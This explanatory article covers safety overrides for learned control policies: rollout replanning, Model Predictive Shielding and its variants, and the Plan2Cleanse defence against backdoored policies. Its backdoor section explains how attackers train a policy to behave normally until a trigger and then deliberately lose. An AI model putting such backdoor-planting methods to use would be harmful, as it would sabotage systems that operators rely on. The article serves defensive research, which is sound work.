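# Replanning over short simulated rollouts to override a learned control policy

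## How a planner can check and replace a policy's next action

A control policy is a rule that maps a controller's observations to its next action. In a learned policy, the rule is a function, usually a neural network, trained by trial and error or from demonstrations rather than built from an engineer's equations. Such networks can control legged robots, manage radio networks and play board games, but an operator can learn very little from their parameters about how they will act in an unfamiliar situation.

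One safeguard runs a second program, a planner, alongside the policy without changing the policy's parameters. When the policy's next action looks suspicious, the planner simulates several alternatives a few steps ahead. The machine then overrides the policy by executing the best alternative. This method builds on predictive control, which re-optimises a short plan while the machine is moving. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) traces predictive control to the late 1960s. By the 1990s, researchers were also using simulated games to correct the moves of weak backgammon networks.

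### A walking robot about to fall

In *Humanoid*, a task from Gymnasium, a software library of simulated control problems, a two-legged robot has to walk forward as fast as it can without falling. Every 0.015 seconds, the controller receives an observation, a list of 348 numbers that covers the positions and velocities of the robot's body parts, their masses, and the forces on them. The controller then outputs an action, which in this task is a set of 17 torques, one for each powered joint. The state is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at that moment, which is enough to predict what follows from any given action.

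After each step comes a reward, a number that grades the step. The robot earns 5 points for every step on which the centre of its torso stays between 1.0 and 2.0 metres high, plus 1.25 points for each metre per second of forward speed, minus small penalties for effort and for hard contacts. The run ends when the torso leaves that range, or after 1,000 steps (15 seconds). Adding up the rewards gives the return. Over *H* steps it is

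$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the reward on step $j$ and $\gamma$, a discount factor of at most 1, can make later rewards count for less.

A simulator is any model that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. The Gymnasium robot has an exact simulator because the robot itself exists only in a physics program, but any simulator of a physical robot is an approximation.

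### The override loop

Suppose the robot has stumbled, and its torso is at 1.04 metres and sinking. An override then goes as follows.

1. The controller measures the current state, and the policy proposes an action, say the torques of an ordinary stride.
2. A gate, which is a test on the state or on the proposed action, decides whether the situation is suspicious enough to intervene. If it is not, the robot executes the proposal and the planner does nothing.
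3. If the gate opens, the planner assembles a set of candidates (actions or short action sequences) and simulates each one for *H* steps from the current state. Each simulated run is a rollout, and *H* is the horizon.
4. The planner scores every candidate, typically by its simulated return, and compares the scores.
5. The robot executes the first action of the winning candidate. The planner discards the rest of that rollout.
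6. One step later the controller measures the new state, and the loop starts again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizon is four steps and the score counts only the 5 points for each upright step. The policy's own stride drops the torso below 1.0 metre on the third step, so it scores 10. A wide sidestep delays the fall to the fourth step and scores 15. Bending one knee while swinging the arms back keeps the robot upright for all four steps and scores 20, so the robot executes the first torques of that movement. With a two-step horizon, all three candidates would have scored 10, and the planner could not have used the scores to choose among them.

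Replanning means making a new plan at every time step, as in steps 5 and 6. In pyRDDLGym's software tutorial *Closed-loop replanning with JaxPlan*, the planner optimises over a five-step horizon, takes the first action, observes the resulting state, and repeats. Most of each plan is discarded, but each new plan starts from a measured state instead of a predicted one. Bajcsy (2026), in lecture notes on robot safety, presents the same cycle as a way to get both a runtime monitor and a fallback without computing either in advance.

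The planner can be simple. Howell and colleagues built one as a teaching baseline that adds random noise to the current plan to make a set of variants, simulates them along with the unaltered plan, and keeps the best. They found it surprisingly competitive with planners that compute derivatives of the physics.

Whether all this fits between two actions depends on the simulator's speed. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, a defence against sabotaged policies, use 500 rollouts of four steps for each override of a simulated humanoid. Howell and colleagues report that the physics engine MuJoCo runs a humanoid 4,000 times faster than real time on one processor thread. At 0.015 seconds a step, 2,000 simulated steps amount to 30 seconds of robot time, so the physics alone would take about 7.5 milliseconds, half the interval before the next action is due. (This is only a rough estimate.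 It combines figures from three different humanoid set-ups and leaves out the time to query the policy's network.)

### Five design choices

Systems that follow this loop can differ a lot, mostly in their choice of gate, candidates, tail policy, score and simulator.

The gate determines how often the planner acts. A strict gate, which rarely calls the planner, may let a bad action through. A loose one uses computation at harmless moments and gives more control to the planner, which may perform worse than the policy. Some systems have no gate and plan at every step.

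When there are few legal actions, as in a board game position with twenty legal moves, the planner can use all of them as candidate actions. It can't list every combination of 17 continuous torques, so it has to sample. Chen and colleagues sample by adding random noise to the learned policy's output, which keeps the candidates close to plausible movement but also close to the action the policy would have taken.

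A rollout usually runs longer than the action being tested, so the planner needs a tail policy to choose the remaining simulated actions. This policy may be the learned policy itself or a simpler backup controller that only brings the machine to a stop.

The planner reads a score at the end of each rollout. In an absolute check, it accepts an action only if the simulated outcome meets a fixed standard, such as the torso never dropping below 1.0 metre. In a relative comparison, it takes the highest-scoring candidate among those it ran in the same simulator, regardless of how good that score is.

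The simulator may be a hand-built physics engine, the exact rules of a game, or a world model, which is a simulator learned from data.

### Why rollouts can improve on the policy that generates them

When the learned policy is also the tail policy, the planner judges the suspect policy's action by simulating more of the same policy. This is odd, but it can work because of a result from dynamic programming, the mathematics of sequential decisions, that holds even if the policy is poor.

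Write $V^{\mu}(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ when a base policy $\mu$ chooses every action. Write $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ for the expected return when the controller takes action $a$ once and $\mu$ chooses everything afterwards. Leaving out the discount,

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + V^{\mu}(s') \,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Running many rollouts that start with $a$ and averaging their returns gives an estimate of this quantity. Now define a new policy $\mu'$ that picks, in every state, the action with the highest $Q^{\mu}$. The one-step improvement property is that

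$$V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^{\mu}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) gives a short proof that works backwards from the end of the run. The paper uses costs instead of rewards, so its inequality is reversed. With no steps left, the two policies have equal returns. Assume that $\mu'$ does at least as well as $\mu$ from every state with $k$ steps left. With $k+1$ steps left, $\mu'$ takes its chosen action and then, by that assumption, earns at least what $\mu$ would have earned from the next state, so its return is at least $Q^{\mu}(s,\mu'(s))$. Because $\mu'$ chooses the available action with the highest $Q^{\mu}$ value in $s$, this is at least $Q^{\mu}(s,\mu(s))$, which equals $V^{\mu}(s)$.

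The proof needs only one thing from the planner's choice, namely that it scores no lower than the policy's own action. So a gate that leaves most actions alone does no harm to the guarantee, and neither does a short list of candidates, provided the policy's own action is on the list. (Chen and colleagues do keep it on theirs.)

The other conditions are harder to meet. The simulator must be exact, including the odds of any random disturbance. The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* warns that planning with an incorrect model is likely to produce a suboptimal policy. The planner also needs enough rollouts for the averages to be reliable, as *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) states explicitly. Finally, the rollouts must run to the end or finish with the true value of the tail policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning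 For Economics* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds once an arbitrary estimate replaces that value.

Short rollouts generally break this last condition. Suppose the stumbling robot's planner looks four steps ahead and the score now includes forward speed. Ignoring the penalties, a lunge at 3 metres per second that ends in a fall on the fifth step scores 35 points over the first four steps, while a careful recovery at 1 metre per second scores 25. A planner that adds up only those four steps will choose the lunge. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe their selection rule as a heuristic that favours good short-horizon performance, and claim no guarantee beyond the horizon.

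Even when every condition holds, replanning may not improve on the base policy in the state that matters. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) gives a small example in which the aim is to find the most probable sequence of moves. From state 1, a move either stays there, with a probability *p* above one half, or goes to state 2. From state 2, it either returns to state 1, again with probability *p*, or goes to state 3 and stays there permanently. The base policy always takes the likelier move. With *p* = 0.6 and ten moves, staying in state 1 has a probability of about 0.006, whereas the path through 2 to 3 has a probability of 0.16. A planner finds this path if it tries two moves before the base policy takes over, but not if it tries only one. After a single move to state 2, the base policy returns to state 1, and that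 sequence has a probability of only about 0.004, so the planner stays in state 1.

A robot can have the same problem, since a good torque may bring no benefit in simulation if a faulty tail policy undoes it on the next step. Li and Bertsekas say that lengthening the part of the rollout that the planner controls almost always helps in practice, though artificial counterexamples exist.

### The backgammon test

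*On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) reported an early measurement of how much rollouts improve a policy, using several backgammon players of very different strength. At each turn, the program played out every legal move (about 20 on average) to the end of the game many times with random dice, averaged the points won or lost, and made the move with the best average. Its opponent was TD-Gammon 2.1, a strong neural network trained by self-play, which used no lookahead in this test. A separate test graded single decisions on about 800 positions by their loss, which is the number of points a choice gives up compared with the best move.

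| Base player | Points per game, alone | Points per game, with rollouts | Loss per move, alone | Loss per move, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-1, a single-layer network | −0.52 | −0.01 | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Lin-2, Lin-1 with added noise | −0.65 | −0.02 | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Lin-3, with hand-crafted inputs | −0.32 | +0.04 | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |
| Random moves | not measured | not measured | 0.330 | 0.131 |

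With rollouts, networks at the level of a beginner or a weak intermediate played about as well as a strong advanced player, without any change to their weights. The rollout players' game scores had an uncertainty of about 0.02 points, so Lin-3's lead over TD-Gammon is only suggestive on that measure alone. The test positions also support the lead, since TD-Gammon lost 0.0120 points per move on them. Theory predicted an improvement but not its size, and Tesauro and Galperin write that the size surprised them.

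Backgammon suits the theorem unusually well because the program has the exact rules and dice odds. It did not have an exact model of its opponent, because the base player moved for both sides in the rollouts, while the real games were against TD-Gammon. Each decision took a lot of computation for the time, about a million base-player decisions, or 5 to 10 seconds on 32 nodes of an IBM supercomputer.

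Larger networks were too slow to roll games out to the end, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped their rollouts after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the final position instead of a game result. This is the closest precursor to the short rollouts used to override a policy. It reduced the error of a network with 10 hidden units by a factor of 4.8. TD-Gammon's error fell by a factor of 6.6, but they advise treating that figure with suspicion because TD-Gammon had also produced the data used to evaluate it. GNU Backgammon, a later program, also truncates its rollouts. Its manual explains that truncation reduces sampling error by allowing more trials in the same time, but introduces some systematic error through the estimate at the end.

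### Backdoors, and why retraining may not be an option

The case for overriding a policy that plays badly, rather than retraining it, is strongest when someone introduced the fault deliberately and the operator did not build the policy.

A Trojan policy contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that somebody has planted and that a particular input or sequence of events, called the trigger, switches on. Without the trigger the policy performs normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The trigger can be a small patch in a camera image or something that another agent does. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, planted backdoors in policies for two-player physical contests between simulated bodies, such as sumo, and used an opponent that stands still as the trigger. They first trained one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible, then trained a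 single network to imitate the winning policy until the trigger appeared and the losing one afterwards. The finished network has no visible branch between the two behaviours. In their four test games the trigger cut the Trojan policy's winning rate by 17% to 37%.

Wang and colleagues assume a user who outsources the training or downloads a finished policy, and such a user may have no practical way to repair it. Chen and colleagues list three obstacles to repair. The supplier may let the operator send observations and receive actions but not see the weights. Many repair methods also need clean data, meaning examples known to be free of the attacker's tampering, and the operator of a third-party model may have none. Even with the weights and clean data, repairing a large model can take too much computation. Overriding the policy with rollouts avoids these requirements, but it needs a simulator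 and many queries to the policy per decision.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor either. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their own Trojan policies, the backdoor weakened but remained.

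## Model Predictive Shielding: overriding actions from which a backup controller cannot recover

Model Predictive Shielding (MPS) pairs a learned policy with a backup policy, a controller that only has to bring the robot safely to rest. A program called the shield allows an action only if the backup policy could still do so afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed the method for robots whose policies perform well in training but have no guarantee against crashing or falling over. Unlike fine-tuning, MPS does not change the learned policy's weights, and it assumes nothing about that policy.

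### The recoverability test

The designer first specifies the safe states, such as all those in which a car touches nothing. Some of these states form a safe invariant set, which the machine never leaves while the backup policy has control. A parked car with its brake on is in such a set, as is a robot standing still if its balancing controller is good enough to keep it there.

A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting from it, reaches the invariant set within a fixed number of steps and passes only through safe states on the way. In symbols, let $x_0 = x$ and let the backup policy $\pi_b$ choose every action, so that $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, \pi_b(x_i))$, where $f$ is the simulator. Then $x$ is recoverable if, for some $t < N$,

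$$x_t \in X_{\text{inv}} \quad\text{and}\quad x_i \in X_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for all } i \le t.$$

At every time step, the shield simulates the learned policy's proposed action and then the backup policy from the state that follows. If the backup policy recovers in simulation, the machine executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action. The learned policy regains control as soon as one of its proposed actions passes the test. The test is absolute, unlike the relative comparison in Plan2Cleanse.

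Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. Its controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and its backup policy brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 25 metres. With 28 metres left, the learned policy selects holding the current speed. The shield allows this because it would leave 26 metres, which is enough to stop. The learned policy then selects the same action again, but this would leave only 24 metres, so the shield applies the backup policy instead. The car brakes from 26 metres away and stops one metre short of the lorry.

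The braking takes 2.5 seconds, so the simulation has to last at least that long. If it covered only one second of braking, the shield would reject any action that left the car moving faster than 8 metres per second, because the simulation would end before the car stopped. Too short a horizon therefore makes MPS overcautious, whereas a short horizon made the stumbling robot's planner choose a lunge that ended in a fall.

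### How safety at one step carries over to the next

Bastani proves by induction that a machine under this shield stays safe indefinitely. The machine has to start inside the invariant set, which makes its first state recoverable. Now assume that the current state is recoverable. There are two cases:

- The proposed action passes the test. The next state is then recoverable, because that is what the test checked.
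- The proposed action fails, and the machine executes the backup policy's action. Since the current state is recoverable, the backup policy has a safe path from here to the invariant set, and the next state is simply the next point on that path. It is recoverable too. (If the machine is already in the invariant set, the backup policy keeps it there.)

Either way the next state is recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe.

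In this argument, the learned policy only proposes actions, so the proof holds even if the network has a backdoor, although Bastani did not test a sabotaged network. The shield protects only against failures that the designer specified. It would not stop a backdoor that made the policy lose a game or waste fuel without reaching an unsafe state.

### Why a late override fails

The second case of the proof requires the current state to be recoverable. Suppose the car has no shield, only an alarm that triggers the brakes 20 metres from the lorry. It would hit the lorry at about 9 metres per second. If the brakes came on at 24 metres, one step after the shield would have acted, it would still hit at 4 metres per second. To avoid a collision, the backup policy had to start braking by 25 metres, when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

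Model Predictive Shielding (MPS) tests every action before the machine executes it, because a single unchecked action can take the machine to a state from which the backup controller cannot recover. Calling the planner only when an action looks suspicious saves computation, but the inductive argument that the machine always stays recoverable no longer holds.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup policy. At 24 metres, a planner that considers steering might still find a way to miss the lorry. Later, no sequence of controls will avoid a collision. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) discusses this case for a safety controller that looks for any sequence of actions that stays safe over the next *T* steps. If none exists, a violation is inevitable according to the model, and the controller can give at most *T* steps' warning, in which somebody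 might take more drastic measures.

Their test does not require the sequence to end in an invariant set, so even the warning can come late. With a one-second horizon, a car 17 metres from the lorry would pass the test, because it travels only 16 metres in one second of braking. But it needs 25 metres to stop, so if it can only brake, it is already certain to crash.

### What the designer has to supply

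Bastani's proof assumes an exact simulator with no randomness, and sensors that report the positions of obstacles correctly. The assumption about sensors matters because the shield may use the same inputs as the policy it checks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a safety filter can fail together with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map. The designer must also be able to describe the safe states in a form the shield can test. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) counts this requirement as a limitation of the whole family of methods. Safe states are easy to describe when they depend on the angle of a pole, but much harder to describe for a robot that works from images.

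The backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy drives the machine towards rest. It can be any controller, even another neural network, because the shield simulates it before using it. An equilibrium policy then holds the machine at rest. This policy needs a mathematical proof because it has to work indefinitely, which no finite simulation can check. Bastani uses a linear feedback controller and computes a region around the resting point that the machine cannot leave while that controller is running. The computation requires polynomial dynamics, which his test system doesn't have, so he uses a close polynomial approximation and the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

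In the cart-pole tests, a simulated cart had to move right while balancing a pole. A state was unsafe if the pole leaned by more than 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). On runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was always safe without the shield, which only reduced the distance the cart covered. On runs of 1,000 steps, almost all the states the unshielded policy visited were unsafe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. With a shield that had no recovery policy, the cart was equally safe but hardly moved, because the shield could never let it leave the region around rest. All these tests gave the shield a good model of a system without noise, so they don't show how much simulator error it can tolerate.

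### Random disturbances

If wind or friction can push the machine off course, one simulated run is no longer enough to tell whether a state is recoverable. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) still assumes a known simulator but adds a random disturbance at each step, drawn from a known distribution. The shield simulates the backup policy many times from the same state and, for each future time step, fits a box around all the simulated positions and velocities, so that the boxes form a tube. The shield treats the state as recoverable if the whole tube lies within the safe states and its last box lies within the invariant set.

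How far the tube can be relied on depends on the number of simulated runs, *M*. For a state described by *n* numbers, the condition is

$$M \ge \frac{n \log\frac{2eM}{n} + \log\frac{4}{\delta}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Each box then contains the real state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, unless the simulated runs were unrepresentative, which has probability $\delta$. The resulting theorem covers only one step at a time. Safety cannot be guaranteed for an unlimited period, because a large enough disturbance can come at any step.

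The theorem gives only a weak guarantee at practical sample sizes. Li and Bastani used 1,500 runs on systems with four state variables. With $\delta$ at 1%, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.16 for each box, and these error probabilities add up along the tube. To save time, they computed the tube once, from a fixed starting state, and estimated the invariant set by sampling. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee.

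The evidence for the robust shield is therefore mainly experimental. In three simulated tasks, each with 50 scenarios and three random seeds, it had a measured safety probability of 1.0. Plain MPS was only slightly safer than the learned policy alone, even though the disturbances were small (at most 0.01 per step, and only in the velocities). The robust shield's extra caution reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20% in the hardest task.

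### A backup policy that ignores the task

A backup policy that only knows how to stop can keep a machine safe and useless. The car brakes in front of an obstacle, the learned policy proposes driving at it again, and the car brakes again. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss as recovery regret:

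$$RR = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\, \mathbb{1}(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi_b(s))\big) \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(s)$ is 1 if the shield overrides the learned policy in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,\pi_b(s))$ is the return from taking the backup policy's action once and acting optimally afterwards. The average covers the states that the shielded machine visits and gives earlier ones more weight.

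Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS) keeps the recoverability test as its gate and changes only what happens after a proposal fails. A planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

while passing only through states from which the ordinary backup policy could recover. The machine executes the first action and then runs the whole procedure again. If the planner finds no such sequence, the machine falls back on the ordinary backup policy.

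The last term, $Q$, is the learned policy's own estimate of the return beyond the end of the plan. Without it, a planner that looks five steps ahead could not account for a puddle further along when choosing which side of an obstacle to pass. An error in $Q$ can make the route worse but not unsafe, because the recoverability condition doesn't use $Q$. However, an operator running somebody else's sealed policy may not have access to its value estimate, and if the policy contains a backdoor, the estimate may also be corrupt.

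Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the planner's recovery regret is at most $2B\gamma^n$, where $B$ is the largest error in $Q$ at any state the plan could end in. The factor of 2 appears because errors in $Q$ can raise the estimated value of the chosen plan and lower that of the best one. The bound shrinks exponentially as the horizon $n$ grows, but slowly when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, five steps reduce it by only 5%, and halving it takes 69 steps. The proof compares the chosen plan with the best plan overall, which the planner can select only if that plan never leaves the recoverable states.

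The tests covered 13 simulated tasks, five with a fixed environment and eight with moving obstacles. Those eight combined four layouts with two vehicles, one that can accelerate in any direction and one with two driven wheels. In the gate layouts, the goal lies inside one or two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. DMPS planned five steps ahead. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, and the table gives averages over five random seeds.

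| Layout and vehicle | Overrides per episode, MPS | Overrides per episode, DMPS | Return, MPS | Return, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One gate, free acceleration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two gates, free acceleration | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick gates, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
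| One gate, two wheels | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two gates, two wheels | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thick gates, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Averaged over the table's eight rows, DMPS overrode the policy 21 times per episode and MPS 90 times. The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match the table. The difference was largest with thick gates and free acceleration, where the MPS backup policy kept pushing the vehicle back out of the first gate. With a single gate, DMPS had little room to improve on MPS. On one of the fixed tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill, MPS earned slightly more reward than DMPS (85.1 against 81.2).

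These figures reflect both the override and the training, because each network trained under its own shield and the DMPS networks also learned from the planner's actions. They therefore don't isolate the effect of a better override on a frozen policy. Banerjee and colleagues say that the planner also works with a policy trained some other way, but these benchmarks did not test that. Trajectories from early in training suggest that the value estimate matters a lot. With a poorly trained $Q$, the planner got the vehicle through the first gate, but the vehicle then got stuck at the second for a long time. In a separate test of the horizon, planning one step ahead did much worse than planning five. Nine steps led to faster learning than five but the same final performance.

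DMPS still needs an exact model without randomness, and each override took about 0.4 seconds of planning in unoptimised code.

### Switching back and forth

Frequent overrides can also cause trouble. If a learned policy keeps steering a car out of its lane and a safety controller keeps steering it back, the car may stay legal but weave. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on the extra cost of interventions over a run of *H* steps. When a run has three or more interventions, the bound contains a term that grows with $H^2$. The bound is loose, because they scale the cost of each step to at most 1, so the extra cost can't grow faster than *H*.

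Their driving experiment is better evidence. In the simulator CARLA, a policy trained to hold 8 metres per second drove round a roundabout and hit a patch with no friction. On its own, the policy averaged 8.0 but slid out of the lane and stayed out. A safety controller, using only a simplified model of the car, brought it back. But the average speed fell to 7.1, the lowest speed fell from 5.2 to 1.2, and the variance of the speed over the run rose from 0.79 to 2.1.

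Zhou and colleagues' remedy is policy repair, which uses the interventions as training data. In the simplest version, the network trains on the actions of the combined system until the safety controller no longer has to intervene. The resulting policy drove clumsily, like the safety controller, with an average speed of 7.5 and a lowest speed of 2.4. In a more careful version, an optimiser first makes the recorded trajectories safe while keeping them as close as possible to what the original policy would have done, and the policy then learns from those. This second policy averaged 7.9, never dropped below 5.2 and needed no interventions. When the experimenters removed the slippery patch, it stayed in its lane, while the first policy cut across the inner lane boundary.

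Repair also removes most of the computation needed for each action. The safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its planning problem, 13 times the 0.03 seconds between actions, while the network took 0.0003 seconds. Unlike an override, however, repair requires access to the policy's parameters.

### Shields that intervene less or learn their simulator

An operator can also reduce the number of interventions without changing the policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the caution in MPS to its test of each action, which checks whether the backup manoeuvre would be safe one step from now. An action can fail this test even when the learned policy would have been safe if left alone.

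Suppose the car, 26 metres from the lorry, starts to swerve into an empty lane. After one more step it is still behind the lorry and too close to stop, so MPS rejects the swerve and brakes. A related method, gatekeeper, optimises when to switch to the backup policy. It simulates the learned policy for longer stretches, each followed by the backup policy, and accepts the longest stretch that stays safe. Two seconds of the learned policy would take the car past the lorry, where it can brake safely, so gatekeeper allows the swerve. Kim and colleagues prove that MPS is a special case of gatekeeper, and that gatekeeper accepts the learned policy's action in every state where MPS does.

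The extra freedom depends on predicting the learned policy correctly. Halfway through the swerve, the car has no backup manoeuvre that works. If a backdoor trigger missing from the simulation appeared at that moment, the shield could detect the change but might have no safe action left. MPS would not have entered that state if its one-step prediction was right.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) drops the assumption that the designer knows the dynamics. The shield uses Gaussian processes, which attach an uncertainty to every prediction, to learn its simulator from experience. It allows an action only if the probability of a safe recovery is at least $1-\varepsilon_t$. If the tolerances $\varepsilon_t$ over a run add up to $\varepsilon$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With equal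 tolerances, 99% safety over 1,000 steps requires that each check accept a risk of at most 1 in 100,000. Goodall argues that sampling methods scale badly to such small risks, and computes the uncertainty analytically instead.

The shield had no safety violations in Goodall's simulated control tasks. But the proof requires the model's uncertainty estimates to be well calibrated, and it still takes the backup policy and its invariant set as given. If the true dynamics can push the machine out of that set, reaching it no longer guarantees safety.

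## Plan2Cleanse: how it finds suspicious moments and replaces actions

Plan2Cleanse, the defence by Chen and colleagues, is meant for an operator who suspects that a policy contains a backdoor. Unlike a shield such as Bastani's, it doesn't need a description of the unsafe states or a backup controller that can bring the machine to rest. Before deployment, a search program looks for behaviour by another agent that makes the policy fail, and records what it finds. During deployment, a gate compares the other agent's actions with this record, and a planner replaces the policy's action when those actions match the record. Otherwise, the policy runs unchecked, unlike under MPS.

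### What the attacker and the defender can do

The attacker plants the backdoor by poisoning the training or by tampering with the network afterwards. If an opponent's actions serve as the trigger, they can be spread over tens or hundreds of time steps. Chen and colleagues consider three settings:

- In contests between two simulated robots, the opponent performs the trigger, for example by bending a particular limb.
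- In a simulated mobile phone network, the policy assigns devices to base stations and sets transmission power. One device belongs to the attacker and sends a crafted sequence of signal measurements.
- In Atari games, a patch appears on the screen.

The defender has only black-box access to the policy, so it can send observations and see the resulting actions, states and rewards. It cannot see the network's weights or training data, has no data known to be clean, and does not retrain anything. The defender also needs a simulator in which it can choose the other agent's behaviour, though it cannot control the real attacker. Chen and colleagues consider the simulator a reasonable requirement because developers of safety-critical systems already test policies in simulation.

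Plan2Cleanse treats the trigger's status as part of the state, so the Trojan policy plays to win in some states and to lose in others. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, which Chen's team follow for the robots and the phone network, the policy's memory holds that status. Wang and colleagues chose a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so that the backdoor would stay active after the opponent stopped performing the trigger. The memory fades but can last for hundreds of steps.

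### Searching for triggers before deployment

In the offline stage the search program controls the opponent. It reverses the Trojan policy's reward, $r_t^{(-)} = -\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t^{\text{Trojan}}, a_t^{\text{adv}})$, and looks for the sequence of $T$ opponent actions that does the policy the most harm:

$$\max_{a_{1:T}^{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t^{(-)} \,\middle|\, s_1\right]$$

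*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier defence with the same aim, trained a second policy to play the opponent and provoke failures, then retrained the Trojan policy on the triggers this opponent found. Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of simulated action sequences and runs more of its simulations on the branches that have scored well.

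The program can't list every combination of an opponent's 17 torques, so it needs a rule for choosing which actions to try. Chen and colleagues adapt one from *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020). Each action already tried from a given state has a Voronoi cell, the set of all actions closer to it than to any other action tried there. With probability $\omega$, the program draws its next action uniformly from the whole range. Otherwise it draws one from the cell of the best action so far. Each new action splits a cell, so cells become small where the program has tried many actions and stay large elsewhere.

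To sample from the best cell, the program can draw random points and discard any that are closer to another tried action than to the best one. This avoids computing the boundaries of the cells, which would be very hard in 17 dimensions. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that drawing the points from a bell curve around the best action was faster.

One iteration of the search goes as follows.

1. The program follows the tree from the starting state to a state at its edge.
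2. It picks a new opponent action by the Voronoi rule.
3. It simulates that action while the Trojan policy responds as it normally would, and then continues the rollout up to depth $T$.
4. It passes the score back up the tree, and each earlier state keeps the highest score found below it:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t^{(-)} + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

When the budget runs out, the highest-scoring sequences are the candidate triggers. The program replays each of them and accepts those that reliably cause a failure. For the two-legged humanoid, failure means a fall, which shows up as a sudden drop in the height of its centre of mass. In the phone network, it means that the attacker's device has disconnected another user whose signal was stable. For Ant, a four-legged body, the test is statistical. The program adds up the reversed rewards over the replay to get $r_{\text{sum}}$,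 does the same for 500 random action sequences to get a reference set $r_{\text{ref}}$, and accepts the candidate if it is an extreme outlier:

$$r_{\text{sum}} > \text{median}(r_{\text{ref}}) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(r_{\text{ref}})$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a value from the median. If the values follow a bell curve, the factor 1.4826 converts MAD to a standard deviation, and only about one random sequence in 30,000 would pass.

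All these tests measure harm. They can't tell a planted backdoor from an ordinary weakness that a clever opponent could exploit. This matters little to an operator who only wants to avoid failures, but it means that an accepted sequence is not proof of sabotage. (Chen and colleagues do report that the search accepted nothing when they ran it on clean policies.)

In the last offline step, the program starts from the final state of an accepted sequence, steps back through up to $K$ earlier states, and marks each as dangerous. The gate can then open while the opponent is partway through the trigger. Chen and colleagues give no value for $K$. A small $K$ leaves the planner little time, but a large one causes false alarms by marking ordinary movements that happened to come before the trigger.

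The search can also miss a trigger, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest repeating it with different random seeds, or giving it a larger budget when auditing a policy before release. If the search misses a trigger, the defence fails completely, because the gate has nothing to match and the planner never runs.

### Finding a patch in an image

For Atari, the program searches only a single step, and it searches over screen locations instead of opponent actions. It divides each frame into a grid of 49 cells, each 12 by 12 pixels, and records the policy's action on the original frame. Then it makes 49 copies of the frame, each with a different cell painted over to blend in with its surroundings, and records the policy's action on each copy.

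If the frame contains a trigger, hiding it should restore the policy's normal action, and hiding any other cell should change nothing. The program therefore keeps a frame only if exactly one of the 49 copies changes the action, and counts one vote for the cell hidden in that copy. After many frames, the cell with the most votes is the suspected location. The average of the pixels collected there gives a rough picture of the patch, but the program isn't meant to reconstruct it exactly.

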